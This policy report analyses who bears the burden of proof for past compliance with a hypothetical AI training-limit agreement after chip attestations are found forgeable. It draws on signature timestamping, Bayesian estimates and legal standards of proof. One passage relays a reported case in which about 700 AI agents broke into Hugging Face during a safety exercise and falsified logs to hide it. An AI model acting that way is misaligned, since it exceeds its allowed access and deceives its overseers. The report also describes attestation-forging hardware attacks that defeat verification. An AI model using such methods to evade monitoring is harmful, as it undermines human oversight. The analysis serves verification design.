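# Burden of proof for past compliance with an AI agreement after its verification evidence is found unreliable

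## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Verification lets each party to an international agreement check whether the others are complying. The parties accept evidence from inspectors, sensors and signed records, but someone may discover years later that a party could have forged it. The parties then have to decide what to believe about compliance in those years and who bears the burden of proof. No verified international agreement on artificial intelligence is in force, so this report uses a hypothetical case.

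Two states, A and B, agree to declare every AI training run (the long computation that produces a model) of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For four years, the AI chips in each country send the other state signed statements of what they have been running, and the statements match the declarations. Then a researcher finds a flaw that has been in the chips since the first ones shipped. Anyone who knew of it could have made a chip sign a false statement, and nobody knows whether anyone did.

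The signed statement is an *attestation*. The state being examined is the *prover*, and the state or joint body examining it is the *verifier*. A and B each play both roles. The discovery that accepted evidence could have been forged is a *retroactive invalidation*. The *exposure window* is the period in doubt, from the earliest date someone could have used the flaw to the date the parties contained it. For A and B, it is the whole four years.

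A cheat who carried out a run of 10^26 operations would have had to hide 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds of computing, or about 7,900 chip-years. That is 10,000 chips running for about 290 days, or 30,000 chips for a little over three months. These figures assume that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what a leading data-centre chip of 2023 manages in practice.

### What an agreement might restrict, and what the evidence shows

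A limit on training is only one possible rule. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules on models, data and code for purposes that run from safety to military limits. One of their examples would require developers to test a new model for how far it widens access to weapons of mass destruction before they deploy it at scale. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, take up the training limit because the size of a run is sometimes a proxy for risk, and because the rule breaks down cleanly into things one can check. (Whether such a rule makes anyone safer is a separate matter, as Baker and colleagues say of technical rules in general.)

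Verifiers have to check that the computing a state declares is what the state says it is. They also have to check that the state is doing no undeclared computing, either in the spare capacity of known data centres or at hidden sites. The two checks need different kinds of evidence.

Attestations provide evidence about how known chips are used. A chip holds a secret key, makes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and signs the fingerprint. The verifier checks the signature with a matching public key, but this shows only that something holding the secret key signed the fingerprint. Scher and Thiergart describe the same dependence on the key for attestations of location. A chip can show roughly where it is by how quickly it answers servers around the world, but anyone who extracts its key can fake the answer.

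Network records come from devices that copy the traffic on the links between chips so that an analyst can compare it with the declared work. Training across many chips requires them to exchange large volumes of data continually, whereas a model answering users can run with little bandwidth to the outside. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose capping the bandwidth in and out of a group of chips, which would keep the group from contributing efficiently to a larger training run. Power meters indicate how much computing took place but give little evidence of its purpose.

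A chip inventory tracks each chip from the factory or from a first count. Inspectors visit, recount and install cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. An inventory and a count together establish that the hardware exists and has not been moved, which is useful against hidden data centres but nearly useless for finding out what the hardware computed in the past. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence can fill some of that gap, and they can help with any other part of the problem. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, since it depends on factors such as how many accomplices a cheating state needs and how loyal they are.

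In "compute accounting", a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier tests the register, for instance by re-running samples of the work. The data centre then argues that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. If A declares 50,000 of the chips described above, they supply 200,000 chip-years over four years. One forbidden run needs about 7,900 chip-years, so to rule one out B needs a trustworthy account of more than 96 per cent of the total. Sound attestations could provide that account. Without them, almost all of the chip-years become unexplained again, even though the chips are all still present.

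This is a large part of why designs combine several kinds of evidence. Baker and colleagues propose six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and intelligence. They argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that the layers are "largely independent", so the others would still work if one failed. How reassuring this is depends on how independent the layers are. If a network tap used the flawed chips to sign its logs, the logs would become unreliable along with the chips' attestations.

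The six layers are also a proposal, and much of the technology is unbuilt or has not yet faced a serious attack. Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the chip-based and sensor-based layers until research advances considerably, while the layers that rely on people need less preparation. An early agreement might well have little other evidence to fall back on if its main source fails. A and B are in that position. They relied on attestations, and their other evidence consists of a chip inventory, occasional inspections, and network records that some sites happened to keep.

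### Burdens, presumptions and standards

"Burden of proof" covers two duties that can fall on different people. One is the *burden of persuasion*, the duty to convince whoever decides. Whoever carries it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced or missing. For example, a landlord wants to keep part of a deposit because of a carpet stain, but the tenant says the stain was there before the tenancy, and nobody took photographs. If the landlord carries the burden of persuasion, the tenant gets the money back, even though the decision doesn't establish who caused the stain.

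The *burden of production* is the duty to present evidence, regardless of who has to prove the case. For example, an employer who accuses an employee of padding an expense claim may have to prove it, but can still require the employee to hand over the receipts first.

A *presumption* is something the decision-maker takes as true until someone shows otherwise. After a speeding offence, a traffic authority may presume that the registered owner was driving, and the owner can rebut this by naming the person who was. Some presumptions are conclusive, meaning no evidence can rebut them. A voting age works this way, so even a well-informed child of ten cannot vote.

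The *standard of proof* is how probable a claim must be before one accepts it for a given purpose. A 30 per cent chance of rain is enough to justify carrying an umbrella but not calling off a wedding. Courts likewise require more certainty for a criminal conviction than for an award of damages.

These distinctions matter more for A and B than in an ordinary dispute, where the evidence usually decides the outcome and the burden of persuasion only breaks the occasional tie. After evidence is retroactively invalidated, there may be little left to weigh, so the burden of persuasion can decide the outcome. Suppose B alleges that A made an undeclared run in the second year, and neither side has reliable evidence. A's record stands if B has the burden of persuasion, but A is found in breach if the burden is on A.

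### Lost evidence is neither a gap nor a violation

Suppose inspectors find 20,000 chips in a warehouse that A never declared. This is evidence that A in particular committed a violation, or at least has something to explain. The remaining argument is about how strong that evidence is.

Suppose instead that cameras at one of A's sites were off for three months. This is a gap, meaning that nobody ever had evidence for those months. Nuclear inspectors in Iran faced a gap when monitoring equipment there stopped recording. The verifier could notice the gap at the time, protest, and ask for something in its place, and often a particular party caused it.

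The flaw in the chips creates a different problem, because evidence did exist, the verifier examined it, and both states treated the matter as closed. B may have passed up inspections it could have demanded, and A may have deleted old training logs that seemed unnecessary. The flaw does not incriminate either state, since it gave both the same opportunity to forge attestations, and an honest prover's attestations look exactly like a careful forger's. This report is about what to do when accepted evidence loses its value in this way. Researchers have found hardware flaws in commercial chips that undermine attestations.

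These situations can overlap. If it emerges that A's engineers knew of the flaw in the first year and kept quiet, B has evidence about A's conduct, though not yet evidence of a forbidden run. A forger may also have acted without any government's knowledge. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* relays a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. Whether anyone used the flaw is therefore a wider question than whether A or B decided to cheat, and a state that honestly denies deciding to cheat could still be wrong to say that no one used the flaw.

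### Three candidate answers

The parties could presume compliance for the four years and require anyone who alleges a violation to prove it with evidence the flaw does not affect. This would keep the agreement running and spare honest states from having to prove their compliance again, but it would also benefit a state that had successfully forged evidence.

They could presume violation, so that the verifier may treat a prover as having broken the rules unless the prover shows that it kept them. This removes the forger's advantage, but it requires honest states to prove a negative about years for which they reasonably thought they had already proved compliance. Because the flaw in the example affects both sides, the presumption would also put A and B in breach towards each other at the same time.

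Or they could require *reconstruction*, which means establishing past conduct from evidence that does not depend on the broken component, such as power bills, surviving network records, testimony, and files that can be checked against a hash a party handed over at the time. In the terms above, this puts a burden of production on every prover and delays judgment until a deadline. The rule is attractive but incomplete, because some records will be gone and the parties need to know who loses if the picture is still unclear at the deadline. They therefore still have to choose one of the two presumptions for whatever part of the four years nobody can reconstruct.

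None of the three has to apply to every purpose. B might reasonably presume compliance when deciding whether to stay in the agreement and not presume it when deciding how many inspectors to send next year.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their study as an answer to how the United States and China would verify a bilateral agreement on AI. The two governments are far from having such an agreement. They held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington that ended on 25 September, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for AI incidents. The White House described the dialogue as a place to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China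 to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Nothing in either government's description requires anyone to declare a training run or allows anyone to inspect a chip. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that for the incident channel, each country would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

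US and Chinese officials said more about AI in November but put little in writing. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the leaders met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover best practices for testing advanced models before release. China's account of the 19 November meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The next day President Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would contain or how they would apply.

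Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included this. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

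The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the United States and China had confirmed a session of their formal exchange for 27 November. This is a single outlet's report of a plan, and it remains unconfirmed whether the officials met that day or what they agreed if they did. Before the summit, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

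The published verification designs offer one rule of presumption. Baker and colleagues observe that a state in breach might refuse to cooperate with its verifier, and that an agreement could presume a violation from the refusal, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a breach. The presumption resembles what lawyers call an *adverse inference*, a conclusion drawn against a party because it withheld or destroyed evidence it should have produced. But the rule applies to a state that refuses to cooperate, and for four years A and B did everything their verifiers asked.

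It is less certain whether any published design also settles how to treat past compliance after accepted evidence is found unreliable. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement outside their scope. Baker and colleagues have an appendix on acting on ambiguous findings, and four years of attestations that may or may not be genuine would seem to be such a finding. The literature may therefore already have a rule for this case.

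## What a discovered flaw does to old evidence

An attestation counts as evidence because of a secret key in the chip, a chain of certificates leading back to the chip's maker, and a fresh challenge from the verifier. Each protects something different, so a flaw that breaks one can leave the others intact.

### What an attestation proves

In AMD's server processors, a small security processor inside the chip signs a report listing the machine's configuration, a fingerprint of the software it started with, and the version of its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip). Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain that the signing key depends on a secret unique to each chip and on the firmware version. AMD designed it so that old firmware could not compute the key for newer firmware, which should stop an outdated machine from passing as an updated one. A valid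 signature also shows that nobody has altered the report since it was signed, but to accept the report as true, the verifier has to trust that the chip measured itself correctly and that the key never left it.

The certificates show that a key belongs to a genuine chip. B cannot recognise the keys of A's 50,000 chips unaided, so the maker signs a certificate for each one, and B traces the signatures back to a root key that the maker publishes. The certificates do not show where the chip is or who can get at it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by someone who works for a company that uses such chips, gives an example. Anyone with a suitable machine can run Google's published firmware at home, and the resulting attestation looks just like one from a Google data centre.

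To establish when a report was signed, B sends a random number as a challenge, and A's chip includes it in the text it signs. Nobody could have predicted the number, so the chip must have signed after B sent it and before B received the answer. Without something like this, the date in a report is just another claim. Barker (2009), in *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness*, written for the US standards agency NIST, warns that a signing time inside a signed message gives no assurance unless there is some reason to trust its accuracy.

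Barker also explains how timestamps can narrow down when a message was signed. A trusted authority issues a signed note of the current time. If A signs its message together with that note, B knows that A signed after the time in the note, although A may have written the message earlier. If the authority then timestamps the signed message, B also knows that the signature existed by the time in that second timestamp.

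B therefore relies on the key to verify an attestation's content, and on the challenge and its own records to verify the timing. If the key leaks, B loses its assurance about the content but keeps most of its assurance about the timing.

### Which evidence fails and which survives

Suppose that in year five A hands over a file of signed attestations from one of its sites, dated to year two, which B never collected at the time. Before the discovery, this would have been good evidence. Now anyone with the chips' keys could have written the file last week and backdated it. Without independent evidence of when it was made, a signature no longer proves anything about any date in the key's life, because even someone who stole the key last month can sign for any date, including dates when the chip was secure.

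B logged most of its attestations as they arrived during the four years, so nobody can backdate them if the log is sound. But A could have forged them at the time, because a forger who holds the key can answer a fresh challenge as easily as a genuine chip can. A logged attestation still proves what A claimed on a given day, but it no longer proves that the claim was true.

The log is useful because a forger in year two had to settle on a story without knowing which power bills, network records or defectors would turn up in year five. B can check that story against whatever turns up, and A cannot revise it. But if a joint body is to decide the matter, A will point out that B could have deleted or altered entries, so a log that both states signed or a third party timestamped is much stronger than one B kept alone.

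A leak of the chips' keys does less damage to commitments. Suppose A kept its training logs secret but gave B a hash of them every month as a *commitment*. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and with a sound method nobody can find a second file with the same fingerprint. If A now reveals the logs for a given month, B can recompute the hash and confirm that these are the logs A had then. This check doesn't use the chips' keys, so the leak doesn't affect it. However, B still needs A to have kept the files, and A could have committed to false logs in the first place, so how useful a commitment is in rebuilding the record depends on what else B can compare it with.

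A flaw in one component does not weaken evidence from an unrelated one. An inspector's count of the chips in a hall is as reliable as before, as is an electricity company's bill. It is harder to decide what counts as unrelated. Just and van Oorschot (1999), in *Addressing the Problem of Undetected Signature Key Compromise*, give a useful test in their proposal for a second check on digital signatures. The second check's secrets and algorithms must be independent of the first's, so that breaking one check reveals nothing about the other. They suggest that even a phone call from the signer, which involves no cryptography, would do.

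By that test, matching attestations from two of A's sites are not independent if the same maker's chips produced both. B has to trace each record from where it was made to where B stored it, and ask whether someone exploiting the flaw could have changed it along the way.

### Four dates and the exposure window

B's logged attestations keep their full value if B received them before anyone could have exploited the flaw. The parties therefore have to agree on when the doubtful period began and when it ended, and there are four dates they might use:

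- when the flaw came into existence, usually when the maker finished the design or shipped the first chips;
- when someone could first have exploited it;
- when some party first knew of it;
- when the parties contained it.

Just and van Oorschot drew up a similar timeline for a stolen signing key. It runs from the theft to the owner's first suspicion, then to the report, its arrival at the certificate authority, its publication, and finally users hearing of it. They call the time between theft and suspicion the period of undetected compromise. In the worst case, nobody ever notices, and the thief can keep forging signatures at least until the key's certificate expires. Their timeline begins with an actual theft, but in the case of A and B there may never have been one, so the exposure window has to begin when a theft became possible.

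The flaw in their chips was there from the start, and with nothing to show that it was harmless at first, the window is the full four years. But suppose experts later agree that nobody could have exploited the flaw until the end of the first year. Suppose also that a memo turns up in which an engineer at the chip maker described the flaw at the end of the third. If containment comes at the end of year four, A's 50,000 chips give these results:

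| Window starts when the flaw | Length | Chip-years in doubt | Share B must account for to rule out one forbidden run |
|---|---|---|---|
| came into existence | 4 years | 200,000 | 96% |
| could first be exploited | 3 years | 150,000 | 95% |
| was first known, according to the memo | 1 year | 50,000 | 84% |

In principle, attestations should be doubted only from the date when someone could first have exploited the flaw, because earlier ones were as reliable as everyone believed. If nobody can establish that date, the parties have to use the date the flaw came into existence.

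The memo shows that one person knew of the flaw by the end of year three, but someone else may have known earlier and kept quiet. The date of first knowledge is therefore an unreliable start for the period in doubt, even though nobody can deliberately exploit a flaw they don't know about. Any new document can only move that date back. The shorter period wouldn't clear A either, because A could have completed a forbidden run in about 58 days using all 50,000 chips.

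The start date also depends on scale. Forging one chip's report would not have hidden a run on 10,000 chips. If the flaw had to be exploited chip by chip, the window should start when a state could have done so thousands of times undetected, which may be later than the first successful attempt in a laboratory.

The end of the window is no easier to date, because a fix protects a chip only once someone has installed it. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025), Google's researchers reported a flaw in four generations of AMD server processors on 25 September 2024. AMD fixed it on 17 December, and the public learned of it on 3 February 2025. A few people therefore knew of the flaw for more than four months before the public did, and machines whose owners were slow to update stayed exposed for longer. AMD said in its bulletin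 that users could check a machine's attestation report to confirm that it had the fix. A verifier can then sort later reports machine by machine instead of choosing one date for all of them, unless the flaw also lets someone forge that part of the report. For A, every six months of delay in containment would add 25,000 chip-years, enough for three more forbidden runs.

A and B will probably argue less than expected about the first two dates. They use the same chips, so any short window A claims for itself would also apply to B. But each state has its own dates for knowledge and containment. B may suspect that A's intelligence services found the flaw years before the researcher did, and A holds the documents that would settle the question. A may say that it updated its chips within a week, but the main evidence of the update is attestations from those same chips.

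Just and van Oorschot saw a similar conflict over ordinary signatures. A signer who regrets a contract can claim that someone stole his key before he signed, even if no theft happened, while an honest victim may not know when the theft took place. Holding signers to every signature is unfair to these victims, but people who relied on the signatures lose out if signers can disown them. Provers in an AI agreement usually have the opposite incentive, because they want their old attestations to stand. But if a genuine attestation from year two recorded a violation, A would have a strong reason to call it a forgery.

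### Rules that long-term digital signatures already use

Archives sometimes have to keep signed documents for 30 years or more, and the keys and algorithms used for the signatures can fail in that time. Archives have worked out rules for deciding which old signatures to still trust.

The basic rule is that a signature remains valid if a trusted timestamp shows that it existed before the key became unreliable. Just and van Oorschot call timestamping necessary but not sufficient, because the rule can only use the detected or reported date of compromise. If the key was actually stolen earlier, every forgery made in between counts as valid. For A and B, if the window covers all four years, no attestation predates it, so none remains valid under the rule. If the window opens after the first year, B can keep all the first-year attestations that it logged at the time.

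The certificates used on the internet can record this kind of date. When a certificate authority withdraws a certificate, it publishes the date on which it processed the withdrawal. Cooper (2008), in *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile*, also provides for an "invalidity date", which can be earlier than the withdrawal and is the date on which the authority knows or suspects that the key was compromised. In *CA/Revocation Reasons*, Mozilla asks authorities to move the withdrawal date back if they learn that the compromise came first, although it acknowledges that this is an exception to the practice in Cooper's standard. So there is precedent for deciding that signatures people accepted in good faith were made after the key was compromised.

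The usual software check is less helpful. Cooper's standard requires programs to be able to tell whether a certificate is valid today. Checking whether it was valid at an earlier time is optional, and the standard provides no mechanism for times outside the certificate's validity period. If the designers of an AI agreement adopted only the required check, B could not use it to find out whether a chip's key was good on a particular day in year two. The designers would have to add that function and keep the old certificates and withdrawal lists it needs.

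Timestamps also become unreliable over time, since they rely on keys and algorithms of their own. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) describes how an archive can renew them. Before a timestamp becomes unreliable, the archive obtains a new one that covers it, which proves that the old one existed while it was still reliable. The chain of timestamps remains valid as long as each one was valid when the archive obtained the next.

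An archive can cover many files with one timestamp. It hashes each file, combines the hashes in groups and hashes the results, repeats this until a single hash is left, and has that hash timestamped. If A's 50,000 chips each produced one report a day, a single daily timestamp would cover them all. If A combined the hashes in pairs, it could later prove that any one report belonged to the set by supplying about 16 other hashes, without revealing the other reports. Deleting some reports would not damage the proof for the rest. If the hashing method becomes weak, adding a new timestamp to the old one is not enough, and the archive has to hash all the original files again.

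Renewal works only if there is warning of the flaw. Once a flaw has come to light, a new timestamp on B's old attestations proves only that they existed on the day B obtained it, which nobody disputes. Gondrom and colleagues recognise that an algorithm may have been weak before this was publicly known, and that a timestamp authority may turn out to have been untrustworthy. They note that a weak algorithm can affect many authorities at once, whereas a stolen key affects one. They recommend keeping at least two evidence records from the start, with different hash algorithms, signature algorithms and timestamp authorities. A and B could have done this, but neither can create the second record now.

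These rules are also of limited use to an AI agreement, because most of them protect an honest signer against a thief, and under the agreement the signer may be the cheat. Just and van Oorschot propose giving the signer a second secret and having a trusted register confirm each signature. In another version, signatures take effect only after a waiting period, during which the signer checks in with the register and would notice any signatures it had not made. If A is forging attestations from its own chips, it holds both secrets and has no wish to report anything. Outside timestamps and logs held by the verifier are much more useful here because they don't depend on A's honesty. But they only establish when A made a statement, and B also needs to know whether the statement was true.

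### Two findings in real chips

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025), showed that an attacker with physical access to current Intel server processors with fully trusted status could extract their attestation keys and then sign any report. Intel's own *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD did the same, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

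The makers' reply makes sense for a customer who rents computing from a cloud company and trusts it to guard the building. It doesn't reassure B, because under an AI agreement the prover owns the building and has unrestricted physical access. The finding also applies to AI chips, since Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation while running work without any of the protections it was supposed to confirm.

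If A and B had been relying on these processors, the reports already on file would be in doubt back to the day each machine came under the prover's control. The publication date shows only that the attack was possible by then. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, and Chuang and colleagues brought it below $1,000. A state could easily have paid the higher price, so B can infer little from the fall in cost about when A could first have carried out the attack.

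There may also be no containment date of the usual kind. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that the weakness will last as long as the hardware does, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot fix the relevant part with an update. Guards, seals or cameras outside the chip would have to keep the prover away from it. Chuang and colleagues describe some users moving in this direction by checking where a chip is and using lists of chips known to be in secure places.

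Only safeguards that were in place when the old reports were made might help support them now. Suppose B's inspectors had sealed some of A's servers on arrival and found the seals unbroken every year. The unbroken seals suggest that nobody reached the keys, though they don't show what the servers computed. B can therefore give the attestations from those servers more weight than the others. For this reason, inspection records are worth keeping even if they seem redundant while the attestations are trusted.

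The second finding, which Shen and Qin made public in May 2026, is a way to forge valid reports without physical tampering, for any firmware version on AMD's Milan generation of server processors. It builds on a weakness that AMD had acknowledged in 2021. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first stage of their work as a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021 and that is impossible on newer firmware. AMD had already told the researchers that it saw no need to act on the rest.

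Both sides have a point about the containment date. On a machine that runs the newer firmware, the first stage fails, as AMD says. But a remote verifier learns which firmware a machine runs from its attestation report, and Shen and Qin showed that the report can misstate this. A prover could keep one machine on old firmware and have it produce reports that describe an updated machine. A verifier who has only the reports can therefore no longer confirm containment in 2021. An inspector who had checked the firmware independently could confirm it for the machines they checked.

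Sources disagree even about which version was the first safe one. AMD's 2026 notice gives it as 1.0.0.3, while CIRCL's *CVE-2021-26315 (GCVE-0-2021-26315)* (2021), a public record of the original weakness, lists every version before 1.0.0.4 as affected. The discrepancy wouldn't matter in most settings, but it might matter a good deal to a state that had filed a year of attestations from machines on 1.0.0.3.

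Both teams proved that forgery was possible, but neither offers evidence that anyone had forged a report to deceive a real verifier. Finding the flaw therefore removes a reason to believe A's attestations but does not give a reason to think they are false.

Evidence of forgery would have to come from the reports themselves or from something that contradicts them. Two reports might describe different work on the same chip at the same moment. A report might name a firmware version the maker had not yet released, or come from a machine an inspector had seen switched off that day. B can search four years of logs for contradictions like these. If B finds none, how far its confidence should still fall depends on how likely A was to cheat in the first place and how likely a careful forger was to leave such traces.

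## How far confidence should fall and how strong new evidence must be

B can roughly estimate its loss of confidence using Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim given some evidence. The claim here is that A broke the agreement at some point in the four years. The evidence is A's clean record, meaning every attestation B received matched what A had declared.

### What a clean record is still worth

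The calculation needs four inputs:

- *k*, the chance that A knew of the flaw in time to use it;
- *p1*, the chance that A violated the agreement if it knew;
- *p0*, the chance that A violated the agreement if it did not know;
- *d*, the chance that sound attestation would have exposed a violation.

If A knew of the flaw, it could forge whatever it needed, so its record would be clean whether or not it complied. If A did not know, its record would be clean if it complied, or if it cheated and the attestations happened to miss it. The chance of a violation together with a clean record is therefore k·p1 + (1−k)·p0·(1−d). The chance of a clean record for any reason is k + (1−k)·(1−p0·d). Dividing the first by the second gives the chance that A cheated, given that its record is clean:

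[k·p1 + (1−k)·p0·(1−d)] / [k + (1−k)·(1−p0·d)]

Suppose p0 is 0.10 and d is 0.9. These inputs, like all the others in this section, are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real state. While B trusted the attestations, it took k to be zero. The formula then gave 0.01/0.91, so four years of clean attestations had reduced B's suspicion from 10 per cent to 1.1 per cent.

Suppose that after the discovery B sees a 30 per cent chance that A knew, and a 30 per cent chance that a state with that knowledge would have cheated. The formula then gives 0.097/0.937, or a 10.4 per cent chance that A cheated.

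That is slightly more than the 10 per cent B started with, even though the clean record lowers B's suspicion. The original 10 per cent was for a state that expected its verifier to catch it if it cheated, and a state that secretly knew how to beat the verification would have lost that fear. Allowing for this, B's suspicion without any record would be 16 per cent, and the clean record brings it down to 10.4. If knowing about the flaw had not made A more likely to cheat, the figure would have been 3.9 per cent, so most of the rise from 1.1 comes from the lost deterrence.

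Changing one input at a time gives an idea of which ones matter:

| Input | Value used | Result if halved | Result if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| k (A knew) | 0.3 | 5.8% | 19.1% |
| p1 (A cheats if it knew) | 0.3 | 5.5% | 20.0% |
| p0 (A cheats if it did not know) | 0.1 | 9.7% | 11.9% |
| d (sound attestation detects) | 0.9 | 13.3% | 9.7% (at the maximum, 1.0) |

The result depends mostly on k and p1, and about equally on each, because their product accounts for 0.09 of the 0.097 on the top line. The detection rate now makes little difference. k is easier to investigate than p1, because the chip maker's correspondence, the files of A's intelligence services and the dates on which A updated its machines all bear on whether A knew. To estimate p1, B's officials must judge A's intentions and what it would have done with that knowledge, and they will disagree among themselves.

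A and B will also disagree with each other. If A never knew of the flaw, its government may be quite sure that k should be zero, but it has no easy way to prove its ignorance to B. A will make the same calculation about B, and each will find the other's inputs insulting.

The formula assumes that a state that knew of the flaw could forge evidence without leaving any contradictions. B can relax this assumption by searching its logs for them. If half of all forgers would have left a contradiction and B finds none, the 10.4 per cent falls to 5.8 per cent. If nine in ten would have left one, it falls to 1.9 per cent, close to B's original figure. A thorough search that finds nothing therefore helps an honest prover, provided that experts can estimate with some confidence how often forgers leave contradictions.

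### When a probability justifies a response

Whether 10.4 per cent is high enough to act on depends on the action B is considering. Let p be the probability that A cheated, W the loss from wrongly treating a compliant party as a violator, and M the loss from leaving a real violation unanswered. The expected loss is (1−p)·W if B acts and p·M if it does nothing. Acting therefore has the smaller expected loss when p·M > (1−p)·W, or equivalently when p > W/(W+M).

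W varies widely between responses, so the table below gives each response its own W and keeps M at 20 units. The last two columns give the strength of new evidence that B would need before responding, first if it still trusted A's record and then after the discovery. Strength is how many times likelier the evidence would be if A had cheated than if A had complied.

| Response | W | Act above | Evidence needed, record trusted | Evidence needed, record in doubt |
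|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra inspections and demands for records | 1 | 4.8% | 4.5 | none |
| Suspending A's benefits under the agreement | 20 | 50% | 90 | 8.7 |
| Declaring A in breach and withdrawing | 180 | 90% | 810 | 78 |

At a probability of 10.4 per cent, B is justified in inspecting but far from justified in anything harsher. No single standard for every response would allow the inspection and rule out the harsher responses. If the agreement required a 50 per cent probability before any response, B could not inspect, even though doing nothing has an expected loss of 2.1 units and inspecting has one of 0.9. If the agreement set the standard at 5 per cent to allow inspections, B could also suspend A's benefits, even though suspending them has an expected loss of 17.9 units and doing nothing has one of 2.1.

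The simple version of the formula, if anything, undervalues inspections. It assigns no loss to a correct response and leaves out what B learns from it, but the main reason to inspect is to get a better estimate of p before deciding on anything drastic.

The evidence columns use the same rule in a different form. A probability of 10.4 per cent means odds of about 1 to 8.7 that A cheated, and B multiplies those odds by the strength of each new piece of evidence. Suppose an electricity company's records show an unexplained surge at one of A's sites, and that half of violators but only one in twenty compliant states would have produced such a surge. The surge is ten times as likely from a violator, so its strength is ten, and it raises B's probability that A cheated from 10.4 per cent to about 54 per cent. When B still trusted the attestations, the same surge would have raised it from 1.1 per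 cent to only 10 per cent.

So discovering the flaw reduces the new evidence needed to convict A, even though the standard of proof hasn't changed. If A complied, it may feel that B has changed the rules, and in a sense its complaint is fair, since it has lost a defence through no fault of its own. To bring the probability of a violation back down to 1.1 per cent, B would need evidence about ten times likelier to come from a compliant state than from a violator. This calculation doesn't settle which state must find the evidence, which depends on how the burdens are assigned.

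### The standards that courts and governments use

Courts seldom attach numbers to their standards of proof, but the standards roughly fit the threshold. Civil courts in England decide most cases on the balance of probabilities, which means a claim succeeds if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be true. That threshold is right when W and M are equal, and they are nearly equal in disputes about money, because a wrong award costs one side about as much as a wrong refusal costs the other.

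American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence for some decisions that take more than money from a person, such as committing someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will. Lawyers who put a figure on this standard often suggest about 75 per cent. Criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means the harm of a wrongful conviction (W) is ten times the harm of a mistaken acquittal (M), the threshold for conviction is a 91 per cent probability of guilt.

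The World Anti-Doping Code requires the accusing body to prove a violation to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the tribunal, a standard it places above a balance of probabilities and below proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (2018) describes the standard as constant, but adds that a more serious allegation needs more cogent evidence. One possible reason is that serious wrongdoing may be rarer, so it takes stronger evidence to reach the same probability. Another is that a serious finding may do more harm if it is wrong, in which case the required probability should itself go up. The first reason fits better with the court's insistence that the standard is constant. Which reason a tribunal adopts matters for A and B, because the discovery of the flaw weakens the first reason for demanding strong evidence but not the second.

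In 2007, the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, had to decide what standard of proof applied to Bosnia and Herzegovina's claim that Serbia had committed genocide. Bosnia argued for the balance of probabilities because the case was about breach of a treaty. The court instead held that charges of exceptional gravity against a state require evidence that is "fully conclusive", and it applied the same standard to whether the acts were attributable to Serbia. For the lesser claim that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide and to punish those responsible, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. It found that genocide had taken place at Srebrenica, and that Serbia had not committed it but had broken its duties to prevent and punish it.

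An undeclared training run is a much less serious charge than genocide, so a tribunal might well accept less than conclusive proof of it. B may also want to allege that A's government forged its attestations for four years, which is more serious than an undeclared run. If a tribunal required fully conclusive evidence, A would be very unlikely to lose, whatever it had done, because the flaw has removed the evidence most likely to be conclusive.

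Governments that assess each other's compliance without a court can grade their findings instead of choosing between guilty and not guilty. In January 1984 President Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet compliance with arms control agreements. It found outright violations on chemical and biological weapons. It said a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk was "almost certainly" a violation of the treaty on missile defences, deployment of the SS-16 missile was a "probable" violation, and some underground nuclear tests were a "likely" violation of the limit on their size. The following year the administration called the radar a violation without qualification, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted it was one. Recent US reports also use a weaker finding, that an activity "raises concerns" about compliance, which the State Department applied in 2020 to work at China's Lop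 Nur nuclear test site.

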